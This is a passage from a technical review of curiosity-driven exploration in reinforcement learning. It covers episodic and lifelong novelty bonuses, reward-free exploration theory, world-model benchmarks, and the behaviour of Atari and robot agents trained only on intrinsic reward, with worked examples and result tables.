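where $d$ is the distance between two encodings and $d_m$ is a typical distance between neighbours. An identical encoding adds 1 to the sum, while one at the typical distance adds only about 0.001. With ten neighbours, a state identical to all of them earns 0.32, and a state at the typical distance from all of them earns 9.9.

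The lifelong factor $\alpha_t$ is the RND error on a scale where an average error gives 1 and each standard deviation above average adds 1. For a state whose error is two standard deviations above average, the agent receives three times the episodic reward. The factor never falls below 1, so the agent still receives the full episodic reward the first time it visits a state in an episode, even if the state is familiar from many earlier episodes.

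Because this reward never fades, an agent that maximised it together with the game score would never stop exploring. Badia and colleagues therefore train 32 policies in one network, each with a different weight on the intrinsic reward, from 0 to 0.3. They use the policy with weight 0 to play for score. In Pong, an agent with only one exploratory policy scored −9.4, while the agent with 32 policies scored 19.6 out of a possible 21.

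The table separates the effects of the two terms. All five agents build on R2D2, an agent with a recurrent memory, and were trained for 35 billion frames per game. Scores are averages over three runs.

| Game | No bonus | RND only | Episodic only, one policy | Both, one policy | Both, 32 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 10,400 | 3,000 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall! | −3.5 | −0.5 | 15,200 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
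| Private Eye | 32,500 | 19,500 | 40,600 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
| Venture | 2,000 | 2,700 | 46 | 876 | 1,700 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, RND alone did as well as the full agent, and the episodic term alone helped little. In Pitfall!, the episodic term was essential. The full agent visited an average of 46 rooms per episode and had to cross 14 before it got any points. Badia and colleagues suggest that RND does badly in this game because many of the rooms look alike and the on-screen timer keeps producing meaningless novelty.

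In the Random Disco Maze, the agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could and then backtrack, sometimes for dozens of steps. It failed to do this when a fixed random encoding replaced the learned features.

### Agent57

Never Give Up beat the human benchmark in 51 of 57 Atari games. Its successor beat it in all 57, which no agent had done before. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, made three main changes:

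- Separate networks estimate the future game reward and the future intrinsic reward.
- At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm like those in the section on counting picks one of the 32 policies according to recent game scores. The policies differ in how much they explore and how far ahead they look.
- The agent learns from longer stretches of experience at a time.

A toy problem shows why the separate networks matter. An agent and a coin start at random places in an empty room, and touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A strongly exploratory policy gets the most reward by avoiding the coin and visiting every other square, while a policy meant to maximize score should go straight to the coin. When both policies shared a single network, the score-maximizing policy had trouble learning the task as the intrinsic reward grew.

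Agent57 passed the human benchmark in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion to pass it in Skiing. Its median score across games was 1,933% of the human level, lower than the 2,382% of MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model but fails completely in some games, such as Venture.

Curiosity also explains only part of the result. R2D2 with the bandit but no intrinsic reward beat the benchmark in 54 games. The later agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) kept Never Give Up's intrinsic reward.

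### RIDE, NovelD and E3B

Several other methods were designed for maps that change. The formulas below follow Henaff and colleagues, and $N_e(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ in the current episode.

RIDE, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel introduced in 2020, rewards actions that change the agent's situation:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \rVert}{\sqrt{N_e(s_t)}}$$

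The features $\phi$ come from inverse and forward models, as in ICM, but the reward depends on how much the features change, whether or not the agent could predict the change. The agent can therefore still earn a reward for opening a door after it has opened a thousand doors. The count reduces the reward for repeatedly opening and closing the same door within an episode.

NovelD, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2021, pays the agent for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory:

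$$r_{\text{int}} = \max\{b(s_{t+1}) - c\,b(s_t),\, 0\} \quad \text{if } N_e(s_{t+1}) = 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $b$ is the RND bonus and $c$ is a constant. If $c = 0.5$, a step from a state with a bonus of 0.2 to one with 0.8 earns 0.7. The step back earns nothing, since 0.2 − 0.4 is negative.

Both methods count exact states, so they run into the problem from the section on counting. If the screen shows a clock, $N_e$ is 1 at every step. E3B, which Henaff and other colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the count with a measure of which feature directions the episode has already covered:

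$$r_{\text{int}} = \phi(s_t)^\top \Big[\sum_{i} \phi(s_i)\phi(s_i)^\top + \lambda I\Big]^{-1} \phi(s_t)$$

The sum runs over the earlier steps of the episode. Suppose the features are two numbers, $\lambda = 1$, and the agent has seen (1, 0) nine times. The matrix in brackets then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. Another (1, 0) gets a bonus of 1/10, (0, 1) gets 1, and (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.036 + 0.64 ≈ 0.68. States with equal bonuses form an ellipse, which gives the "elliptical bonus" its name. If every state has its own feature, the formula becomes roughly one over the episodic count.

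### When each kind of bonus helps

Episodic bonuses do better than lifelong ones on MultiRoom's changing maps, but Henaff and colleagues show that this advantage depends on what the bonus counts. It can count positions or the messages the game prints, such as "The door opens!" The table gives average rewards over five runs, where "product" means the episodic bonus multiplied by the lifelong one.

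| Environment | Bonus counts | Lifelong | Episodic | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom, always a new map | positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| MultiRoom, always a new map | messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| KeyRoom, always a new map | messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Corridors, one fixed map | positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

The ranking reverses between the first two rows, even though both use the same game. As the lifelong bonus for one kind of feature runs out, the agent moves on to another. This works if the same features are worth reaching on every map, as opening a door is. Reaching the top left corner is only occasionally useful.

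Episodic bonuses fail when the agent can't cover everything in one episode. Suppose one of ten corridors ends in a reward, and the agent only has time to walk down one per episode. Every corridor earns the same episodic bonus, so the agent may settle on any of them, with a 10% chance of choosing the one with the reward. A lifelong bonus runs out in the first corridor, so the agent moves on to the next.

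The pattern also held for images. In Habitat, a simulator of photorealistic buildings, E3B did well while RND and ICM did badly. In Montezuma's Revenge, which has the same map every episode, RND did well and E3B did badly. Multiplying E3B by RND nearly matched RND in Montezuma's Revenge. In Habitat, the product beat the lifelong bonuses but fell short of E3B. The product is therefore a good choice when nobody knows which kind of bonus suits the environment, though it can do worse than that bonus alone.

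On 16 tasks from MiniHack, the family of games that includes MultiRoom, multiplying E3B by RND or NovelD clearly raised the median score, while adding them gave no meaningful improvement. Lifelong bonuses shrink during training while episodic ones don't, so the lifelong bonus eventually has little effect on a sum. Suppose two states both have an episodic bonus of 1, and their lifelong bonuses have shrunk to 0.01 and 0.001. The sums are nearly equal, at 1.01 and 1.001, but the products still differ by a factor of ten.

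### The policy needs a memory too

An episodic bonus depends on what the agent has already seen in the episode, so the current image alone isn't enough to predict whether entering a corridor will earn a bonus. Never Give Up therefore gives the policy a recurrent memory and includes the agent's recent rewards in its input.

*Remember to be Curious* tests how much this memory matters in scans of real buildings. The agent earns a reward whenever its view differs enough from the prediction of the 3-D reconstruction described in the section on noise. The policy is a transformer that sees only the stream of colour images and its own past actions. Limiting it to the last 1, 4 or 16 images made exploration worse, even though the reward still used a complete memory.

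With its full memory, the agent learned to look for doorways and return to junctions. In 100 unfamiliar buildings, it had seen 56.5% of the reachable surfaces after 256 steps. The best rival had seen 52.7%, using a depth camera and an explicit map that the agent did without. By 1,024 steps the lead had almost vanished, at 74.9% against 74.6%. Training the agent still required depth images and exact camera positions, and the method works only if nothing in the building moves.

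### Conditional Information Gain

Joseph and colleagues derive a single reward that reflects both the agent's whole experience and the earlier steps of its current plan, whereas multiplying two bonuses is a rule of thumb. Their method, Conditional Information Gain (CIG), starts from Plan2Explore's reward, the disagreement among five models. Plan2Explore scores each step of an imagined rollout separately, so its plans, like MAX's loops, can collect the same reward repeatedly.

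CIG measures how far the disagreements at two steps overlap. Let $\delta_k^{(t)}$ be the difference between model $k$'s prediction at step $t$ and the average prediction of all $M$ models. The overlap between steps $j$ and $t$ is

$$K_{jt} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \delta_k^{(j)} \cdot \delta_k^{(t)}$$

It is large if the same models deviate in the same direction at both steps, which suggests that one observation would settle both questions. $K_{tt}$ is simply the disagreement at step $t$. The reward is

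$$r_t = \ln\!\Big(K_{tt} + n - \mathbf{k}^\top (K_{<t} + nI)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{k}$ lists the overlaps between step $t$ and each earlier step, $K_{<t}$ holds the overlaps among those earlier steps, and $n$ is a noise floor estimated from the errors of the average prediction. The subtracted part is the disagreement that the earlier steps already explain.

Take two steps that each have a disagreement of 1, with a noise floor of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.9. The value inside the logarithm is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 for the first step. For the second, it is

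$$1 + 0.1 - \frac{0.9^2}{1.1} \approx 0.36$$

The two steps therefore earn rewards of about 0.10 and −1.01. Without overlap, the second step would also have earned 0.10. Plan2Explore would assign the two steps equal value in either case.

The formula comes from a standard rule: the information gained over a whole rollout is the sum of what each step adds to the steps before it. CIG approximates the total by the logarithm of a determinant, which splits into exactly these rewards. (In the example, 1.1 × 0.364 = 0.40, which is also the determinant 1.1² − 0.9².)

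As the previous section explained, five models can supply at most $\ln 5$ nats of information, so a single observation might leave nothing to reward later in the rollout. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by reducing the overlap between two steps from a large matrix to a single number, $K_{jt}$. The reward is then no longer a strict bound on information gain, but when they left out this simplification in a maze with a simulated ant, exploration stalled early. When they left out only the subtraction of overlaps, exploration was slower.

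CIG was tested on twelve tasks without rewards. Seven were ordinary, and the other five were noisy versions of those, in which one of the agent's actions randomly changed colours in the image. All methods used the same world model, rollouts of 15 steps and five runs per task. One of the methods compared with CIG, APT, rewards states that are far from their nearest neighbours in a batch of experience. Another multiplies E3B's bonus by Plan2Explore's disagreement.

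| Task | CIG without noise | CIG with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Seven rooms in a row | about 10 times Plan2Explore's successes | best |
| Key and locked door | about level with APT | best |
| Maze with blocked doors and hidden keys | about half of APT's successes | best |
| Ant in a maze | fastest to cover the maze | kept nearly all its coverage |
| Robot arm with three cubes | best, by a wide margin | not tested |
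| Robot arm with nine buttons | about level with APT and ICM | behind E3B × Plan2Explore |
| Robot arm with a drawer, window and buttons | slower than Plan2Explore and RND | not tested |

In the three noisy grid worlds (the first three rows), every method except CIG and Plan2Explore dropped to almost no successes. CIG and Plan2Explore both use disagreement, so CIG's lead there must come from the rest of its reward. On the button puzzle without noise, APT needed about ten times as many button presses as CIG to find a similar number of configurations.

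CIG had the best average, and its estimated chance of beating any given rival on a randomly chosen task was above 79%. But APT had twice as many successes as CIG in the maze with blocked doors, so Joseph and colleagues go too far in describing CIG as the only method in the top tier on every task.

In the same tests, multiplying E3B by Plan2Explore did worse on average than Plan2Explore alone, and E3B by itself came last. These results seem to contradict Henaff and colleagues, but the episodic term covered only the 15 steps of an imagined rollout, whereas E3B was designed for whole episodes. CIG's subtraction also covers only the imagined rollout, so it doesn't reduce the reward for a room that the agent visited 200 real steps ago. Longer rollouts would help, but the computation grows with the cube of their length, so going from 15 steps to 300 would multiply it by 8,000.

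## Does exploration without a task build world models that later tasks can use?

The CIG experiments measured how much an agent explored, but not whether its world model was useful afterwards. To test this, researchers split training into two phases. In the first, called reward-free exploration, the agent collects experience without task reward. In the second, it receives one or more reward functions and must perform well with little or no further exploration.

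Separating exploration from the task could save a lot of data. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that engineers often change a reward function repeatedly until the agent behaves as they want. Without reusable experience, the agent has to explore again for every version.

### A guarantee for small worlds

Jin and colleagues worked out how much exploration is enough in a world with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, where each step's reward will lie between 0 and 1. Their method has five steps:

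1. Pick a state and a step number. Give an ordinary learning algorithm an invented reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and 0 otherwise. It learns policies that get there as reliably as possible.
2. Repeat this for every state and every step, and pool the resulting policies.
3. Collect data by running policies picked at random from the pool. On reaching its target, each policy tries all the actions equally often.
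4. Count how often each action led to each next state, which gives a table of estimated transition probabilities.
5. When a reward function arrives, compute the best policy for it from the table.

Some states are so hard to reach that no realistic amount of exploration would produce enough data about them, but the proof shows that the agent can ignore them. A state is significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least $\delta = \varepsilon/(2SH^2)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the desired accuracy. A wrong prediction at any state and step changes the expected total reward by at most $H$ times the probability of getting there, and that probability is below $\delta$ for the insignificant ones. There are at most $SH$ combinations of state and step, so wrong predictions at all the insignificant ones together change the expected total reward by at most $SH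 \times \delta \times H = \varepsilon/2$.

For significant states, the data include each action with at least $1/(2SAH)$ of the highest frequency that any policy could achieve. The agent has therefore already tried anything a later policy does often. With enough data, the table predicts every policy's total reward to within $\varepsilon$ for any reward function, even one that an adversary chooses after exploration has ended. If every prediction is off by at most 0.1, the policy with the highest predicted reward earns at most 0.2 less than the best policy.

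The agent needs on the order of $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithms and a second term. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can give this guarantee with fewer than about $H^2S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If the agent knows the reward in advance, about $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ are enough, so not knowing it raises the number needed by a factor of $S$. An agent that knows the reward only has to learn how good each action's results are on average, but one that doesn't has to learn the probability of every possible next state, because a later reward might favour any combination of them.

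With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these formulas give about 4 million episodes for a known reward and at least 400 million for an unknown one. The first term of the method's own bound gives 400 billion. The second term, $S^4AH^7/\varepsilon$, is even larger here, and is smaller than the first only when $\varepsilon$ is below about one in a million. The method's bound is therefore close to the lower bound only when $\varepsilon$ is extremely small. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) gives a simpler algorithm with a better bound.

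These results don't carry over directly to agents that see images, because $S$ is enormous if every possible picture is a state. Later theory replaces $S$ with the number $d$ of features that describe a situation. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) treats worlds that are linear in known features, and *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves a bound of about $H^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$ for a related class. The 2021 paper also describes a negative result, that the number of episodes needed for exploration can grow exponentially with $H$ if only the values of the best actions are linear in the features. An agent with a camera also has to learn its features, so experiments are needed to find out whether its world model will be useful later.

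### Plan2Explore without and with practice

Plan2Explore explores by planning towards disagreement among its models. To prepare the agent for a new task, Sekar and colleagues label its stored experience with the task's reward and train a network to predict that reward from the world model's latent state. They then train a new policy entirely in imagined rollouts. The agent attempts the task either zero-shot, without any task-directed interaction, or few-shot, with a small amount of practice.

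The researchers tested this on 20 simulated control tasks, with camera images as the input. The table compares zero-shot scores after 3.5 million steps of exploration with the scores of Dreamer, a similar agent that received the task reward throughout the same number of steps.

| Task | Plan2Explore | Prediction error | Random actions | Dreamer with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
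| Cheetah Run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Walker Walk | 911 | 889 | 766 | 966 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Reacher Hard | 67 | 124 | 4 | 438 |
| Quadruped Walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
| Average of 20 | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |

Sekar and colleagues say that Plan2Explore "almost matches" the rewarded agent. That is fair for the eight tasks on which they ran all their comparison methods, where Plan2Explore averages 637 and the rewarded agent 702. On the other twelve, the averages are 515 and 690. Random exploration produced better data than Plan2Explore on four of the 20 tasks, so some of them hardly test exploration. A little practice on the task helped. On the first eight tasks, the few-shot average of 644 given earlier compares with 700 for Dreamer, which had the same total number of steps, all of them rewarded.

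The clearest evidence for reusable models comes from a simulated cheetah with four tasks: running forward, running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. Plan2Explore's single model worked for all four. When the researchers tried to learn the other three tasks from data that Dreamer had collected while learning to run forward, the results were about as poor as with data from random actions. An agent that is good at running forward presumably spends little time upside down, so its data contain little about flipping.

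In Jin and colleagues' theory, the planner receives the reward function itself, while Plan2Explore has to learn to predict the reward from labelled experience. If the agent never saw a drawer open, labelling its data can't teach it that an open drawer is worth 10 points.

Two later studies compared more exploration methods. The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (Laskin and colleagues, 2021) included eight methods in a common implementation, where agents trained without reward and then practiced on twelve control tasks. Rajeswar and colleagues (2023) compared seven intrinsic rewards using DreamerV2's world model. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because a much larger comparison has since appeared.

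### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

In that comparison, Keller and colleagues tested 24 intrinsic rewards from three families:

- Curiosity (nine rewards) covers prediction error, disagreement, learning progress, RND and Never Give Up.
- Entropy (four rewards) pays the agent for spreading its visits widely over the possible states.
- Competency (eleven rewards) pays it for producing distinct results reliably, for example through skills that a classifier can tell apart.

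They combined each reward with three ways of training the world model's latent state: reconstructing the current observation (as in DreamerV3), predicting an encoding of the next observation, and matching an encoding of the current one. The intrinsic reward never trained the world model directly, so it could improve the model only by leading the agent to better data. Within one version of the model, differences in results between rewards therefore reflect the data the agent collected.

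The first test was zero-shot. On 25 control tasks where the agent read its joint positions and speeds instead of images, many of the exploration rewards led to scores as high as those of an agent trained on the task. In the 2-D survival game Craftax, the agents explored from images for 5 million steps, and the best reached only 51% of the score of an agent trained on the game's own reward. In Craftax, many entropy and competency rewards did no better than random actions, while plain prediction error did particularly well.

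Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to the structure of Craftax, where many achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent can't make a stone pickaxe until it has found the materials and learned how to combine them. A rewarded agent earns points along this path, but a curious one has no particular reason to follow it. Image inputs alone don't explain the gap, because zero-shot agents performed almost as well as the rewarded agent when controlling a simulated walking robot from camera images.

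The researchers suspect that competency rewards do badly with images because the rewards are hard to estimate. Some of these rewards may also discourage exploration. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested a reward for empowerment, which measures how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next. In a small grid world, an agent with a table of states never left its starting position. A version with DreamerV3's world model explored the first room but never got past the narrow exit. Adding information gain to the reward let the table-based agent explore most of the grid.

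### Practice after exploration

For the few-shot tests, Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience but replaced the task policy with an untrained one. Any advantage therefore came from what the agent had learned about the world, not from movement skills already in the policy.

In Craftax, Never Give Up did best. After 500,000 steps of practice on the task, the agent that had explored first scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. These counts exclude the 5 million steps of exploration, so exploring first reduced the practice needed on the task but not the total experience.

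Keller and colleagues' version of Never Give Up, like CIG, compares each imagined state only with earlier states in the same 15-step rollout. It may therefore discourage short loops, but it can't keep track of a whole episode. This casts doubt on their suggestion that Never Give Up succeeds because its episodic novelty adds a memory that the world model lacks.

More elaborate rewards often did no better than simple ones. The table shows the average gain over starting from scratch, as a percentage of a fully task-trained agent's score. Each figure covers nine settings: the walking robot with joint readings, the same robot with images, and Craftax, each tested with all three versions of the world model.

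| Simple reward | Gain | More elaborate rewards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 17.7 | ICM | 12.8 |
| | | C-TeC | 0.8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8 | MAX | 18.0 |
| | | CIG | 10.7 |
| RND | 20.1 | Never Give Up | 23.8 |
| APT (distance from similar states) | −1.7 | Proto-RL (adds learned prototypes) | 25.8 |

The table doesn't prove that simplicity itself helps, because the methods also differ in their settings and all had to be adapted to the same agent. CIG performed poorly here despite its strong results in its designers' own tests.

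Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity is the strongest family overall. They ranked all 24 rewards in six settings and averaged the ranks of each family's best four, on a scale from 0 to 100. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. But this method favors curiosity over entropy, because the entropy average includes all four of that family's rewards, while the curiosity average leaves out the worst five of nine. Proto-RL, an entropy reward, also has the largest gain in the table above. The evidence for curiosity over competency is stronger, since competency scored lowest even though its average used only the best four of eleven rewards.

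### When more imagination hurts

Training a policy in imagination requires no real experience, so it seems sensible to train it for as long as possible before practice starts. On the walking robot with images, increasing the number of updates in imagination from 5,000 to 50,000 and then to 500,000 improved both the zero-shot score and the result after practice.

In Craftax, training the policy for 50,000 updates gave a better zero-shot score than 5,000 but a worse result after practice. With 500,000, the zero-shot score stopped improving and the result after practice got much worse. Keller and colleagues argue that the model predicts familiar situations well but not the steps that lead further into the game. Longer training makes the policy better at exploiting the familiar part and less likely to leave it, so when practice begins, the agent collects more data like what it already has.

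The result for 500,000 updates is less clear than the other two. The experimenters trained new policies for 5,000 or 50,000 updates on a finished world model, but for 500,000 they kept the policy that had been training while the model was still changing. Some of the damage may come from that early training rather than the number of updates. The comparison between 5,000 and 50,000 doesn't have this problem.

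### Driving

In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) applied the two-phase approach to CARLA, a driving simulator. For 500,000 steps, a simulated car drove around one town with disagreement among eight models as its only reward. They then froze the world model and trained the policy for 10,000 steps with a task reward. The table shows the percentage of successful drives in a town the car had never seen, averaged over four routes.

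| Training | Exploration policy, no practice | Lane following | Collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, then practice | 73 | 94 | 95 |
| RND, then practice | 56 | 95 | 89 |
| ICM, then practice | 49 | 80 | 85 |
| DreamerV3, 510,000 rewarded steps | – | 89 | 88 |

In the town where it trained, DreamerV3, the agent trained with reward, scored 100% on lane following, and the disagreement agent scored 98%. Reward-free exploration therefore helped most in a new town. DreamerV3's lane following fell to 89% there, which suggests that it had learned to drive in one town rather than in general.

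In the first column, "zero-shot" means that the researchers ran the exploration policy itself, which had never trained on a driving task. Every episode ended as soon as the car hit something, crossed a lane marking or drove the wrong way. Because the policy pursued disagreement and could collect no more once an episode ended, it learned a good deal about driving from these rules. The car received no route instructions, so it is unclear how it took the right turnings on about 65% of its attempts at the most complicated route. Khanzada and Kwon say that the figures measure basic driving and not navigation.

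Other limits are more obvious. The agent received images in which the simulator had already coloured every road, car and pavement by type, and it had nine combinations of steering and throttle and no brake. An earlier InDRiVE paper by Khanzada and Kwon also lists identical zero-shot success rates, to two decimal places, for the curious agent and a DreamerV3 agent trained on lane following, which is probably a mistake in one of its tables.

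### Is exploring without a task wasteful?

If a warehouse robot explores 1,000 shelves equally but every later task concerns the same ten, it spends 99% of its time on shelves that will never matter. The extra factor of $S$ in the theory expresses the same problem mathematically. Coverage can also be patchy, as it was in Keller and colleagues' robot kitchen. After exploration, an RND agent opened the microwave every time, but none of the 24 rewards produced an agent that could open the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL ever operated the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts.

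Exploring first can still save steps overall if many tasks reuse what was learned. In Craftax, exploration and practice took 5.5 million steps in total for a single task, compared with 3.1 million for learning from scratch. If a second task benefited equally, the totals for both tasks would be 6.0 million steps with exploration and 6.2 million without it, and each further task would save another 2.6 million. But nobody has shown that other tasks in Craftax would benefit equally, and the cheetah's four tasks all involved the same body on the same flat ground.

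Jin and colleagues' lower bound applies to agents that must be ready for every possible reward function, but real users want only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks. Agents that prepare for fewer tasks might need less exploration. Jin and colleagues leave open whether the extra factor of $S$ disappears if there is one fixed reward that the agent can't see while it explores.

Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, use this fact to guide exploration. A robot at a desk can find novelty by hitting the surface at many different speeds, but a person would try the drawer. Their method gets this preference from a vision-language model, a model trained on images and text that people produced. First, Plan2Explore collects images. GPT-4 then looks at pairs of them and picks the more interesting one, and a network learns to score images from these choices. The agent's world model learns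 to predict the score, so GPT-4 isn't needed during the main exploration phase. The reward is

$$r_{\text{int}} = r_{\text{interest}} + \beta\, r_{\text{disagreement}}$$

where $\beta$ is small in dull situations and larger once the interest score passes a threshold. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 below the threshold and 1 above it, and disagreement is 0.5 everywhere. An empty part of the desk with an interest score of 0.2 earns 0.25. The drawer handle, with a score of 0.8, earns 1.3. The agent first goes to the drawer and then tries whatever it can't yet predict there, which resembles Go-Explore's habit of returning to a promising place before exploring.

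In a simulated robot desk and two dungeon games with keys, this method led to more interaction with useful objects, and Sancaktar and colleagues report that later tasks were quick to learn. But the method still needs a first stage of blind exploration, which took 500,000 to a million steps. If Plan2Explore never opens the drawer, the data that GPT-4 compares won't include an open drawer. The agent also relies on GPT-4's judgments of what matters, which may be a poor guide in a laboratory or on a machine unlike anything in GPT-4's training data.

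In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) take the more radical view that agents should give up general world models and model only what their tasks require, because irrelevant detail makes policies brittle. Their agent learns a mask that hides the parts of DreamerV3's latent state that don't help predict the task's reward. It also practises skills that expose hidden properties, such as lifting two cubes to find out which is heavier. In simulated robot tasks, it usually learned faster than agents with general models and did better on new combinations of familiar objects and skills.

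This method needs the task's reward or a description of the task, so it doesn't solve the reward-free problem. The compact state it learns can also leave out details that a later task needs. In a block-stacking test, the latent state captured the positions of the cubes and the gripper, but not the cubes' sizes or whether the gripper was open. An agent that later had to sort cubes by size would need to learn about size from new data.

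Feng and colleagues' own tests suggest that broad exploration is still useful. When they replaced their agent's exploration with a curiosity-based method, the agent did worse overall, but on new tasks it sometimes beat a version that explored by practising distinct skills. They attribute those better results to the wider coverage of exploration without a task.

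## What do agents driven only by curiosity do?

The experiments in the last section treated exploration as preparation for a task. Researchers have also studied what curious agents do when given no task. The largest such study is Burda and colleagues' comparison of feature spaces across 54 environments.

### Playing without a score

The agents beat random play, a weak baseline, in 70% to 75% of the Atari games. In some of the others, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they did worse than random. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score in such games has little to do with exploration, or that the agents explored badly.

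In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. As the agent removes bricks, the remaining pattern gets more complicated and harder to predict, so its intrinsic reward goes up, and the score rises as a by-product. According to OpenAI's blog post, the intrinsic reward spiked when the agent saw a new arrangement of bricks early in training and when it first finished the level.

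When an agent driven only by curiosity played Pong against the game's built-in opponent, its games kept getting longer while its score levelled off. Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximising the number of bounces. This makes sense if a ball in play keeps creating new situations, while a point leads back to a serve the agent has seen many times. When the agent controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the emulator reached a limit, started cycling through random background colours and stopped responding.

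The curious agent also bowled better than agents trained on the game's score, which was clipped to limit how much a large reward counts. OpenAI thinks the flashing scoreboard attracted the curious agent, because the flashing after a strike is hard to predict. Covering the scoreboard would test this explanation.

The Super Mario Bros. agent discovered 11 levels when the experimenters ran 2,048 copies of the game in parallel instead of 128. It also found secret rooms and defeated bosses. An agent can't predict the details of a place it has never seen, so it keeps earning rewards as it gets further in the game.

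The evidence for these behaviours varies. Burda and colleagues measured the length of the Pong games and counted bounces in a juggling task with one paddle and two balls. But their report that a simulated four-legged "ant" learned something like walking is based on a video. The task's own measure was distance along a track, which is a poor measure of walking when the agent is free to go in any direction.

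### Games that reward curiosity by design

Burda and colleagues suggest that an agent that ignores the score can still do well because game designers arrange their games as a curriculum that keeps showing new things to players who make progress. An agent that seeks novelty therefore tends to raise its score too.

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) tested how closely measures of curiosity agree with task reward and with similarity to human play. They recorded over 2 billion steps of play by up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and Minecraft. For each recording, they calculated the task reward, the variety of images the agent saw, how much those images overlapped with the ones human players saw, and how much information the agent gained about how the game works.

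| | Correlation with task reward | Correlation with human play |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of images | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Task reward | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Exploration and reward are therefore only moderately correlated, even in games that people designed. The link with human play is stronger, but that comparison covers only which images appeared, after shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels, and not what the players did. One of the agents also never acted and scored lowest on every measure, which tends to raise all the correlations.

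If the designers' curriculum explains the good scores, we have less reason to expect useful behaviour in places nobody designed. An agent playing Mario usually has to get past an obstacle that takes skill before it sees anything new, whereas an agent in a forest can find unfamiliar patterns of leaves without learning to do anything. Many simulated rooms for curious robots are also designed in a way that favours useful behaviour, since they contain little besides a few objects to handle.

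### Why curious agents avoid dying

Burda and colleagues report that their agents avoided dying, although death carried no penalty. Their explanation is that dying sends the agent back to the beginning of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, for instance, losing the last life restores the full wall of bricks.

This explanation depends on hiding the end-of-episode signal from the agent. Suppose an agent earns 5 per step in unfamiliar territory and 1 per step on familiar ground, and it needs 100 steps to get back after dying. If rewards continue after death, dying reduces its total reward by (5 − 1) × 100 = 400. If the signal cuts off all later rewards and the agent could have continued for 1,000 steps in unfamiliar territory, dying reduces its total reward by 5 × 1,000 = 5,000.

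If an agent received the end-of-episode signal, any constant positive reward would teach it to survive, as in the earlier Breakout example, and a reward that was always negative would teach it to die quickly. An agent's survival is therefore evidence about curiosity only when the signal is absent.

In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated humanoid with prediction error as its only reward, and it learned to balance in about 2,000 episodes. But each episode ended when the humanoid was about to fall, and the reward was never negative. They point out that the humanoid could therefore collect more reward just by staying upright.

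The explanation also assumes that the starting point is dull. If a game restarted somewhere new each time, the same reward could make dying attractive. Danger can also be a lasting source of reward. Mantiuk and colleagues tested empowerment in a grid with slippery ice and deadly lava. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often died, because it kept trying to predict its random slides on the ice and some slides ended in the lava. The empowerment agent stayed at the start and never died. Adding the two rewards gave more discoveries per death than information gain alone.

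### Montezuma's Revenge without a score

Burda and colleagues also ran RND in Montezuma's Revenge without the game score. The agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms, and one run found 21. They explored more when curiosity rewards continued after "game over" than when the rewards stopped there, as the earlier example of the dangerous jump would suggest.

In the best setting, four of the five runs reached a score of 6,700 at some point. The agent has to pick up keys to open doors, so looking for new rooms earns points along the way. The average score didn't stay that high, because the agent had no reason to repeat these actions once they became familiar.

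RND agents that also received the score often kept playing near things that could kill them once they had collected all the points they could reliably get. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!.

Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. A jump over a skull lasts a moment and may end in death, so the predictor network gets few examples to train on and its error stays high. This would explain how the same agent can avoid dying and still seek out danger. The reward depends only on how unfamiliar the image is, not on risk or excitement. But they based this explanation on watching the agents and didn't test it, for example by making the skull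 harmless.

### Attention to objects

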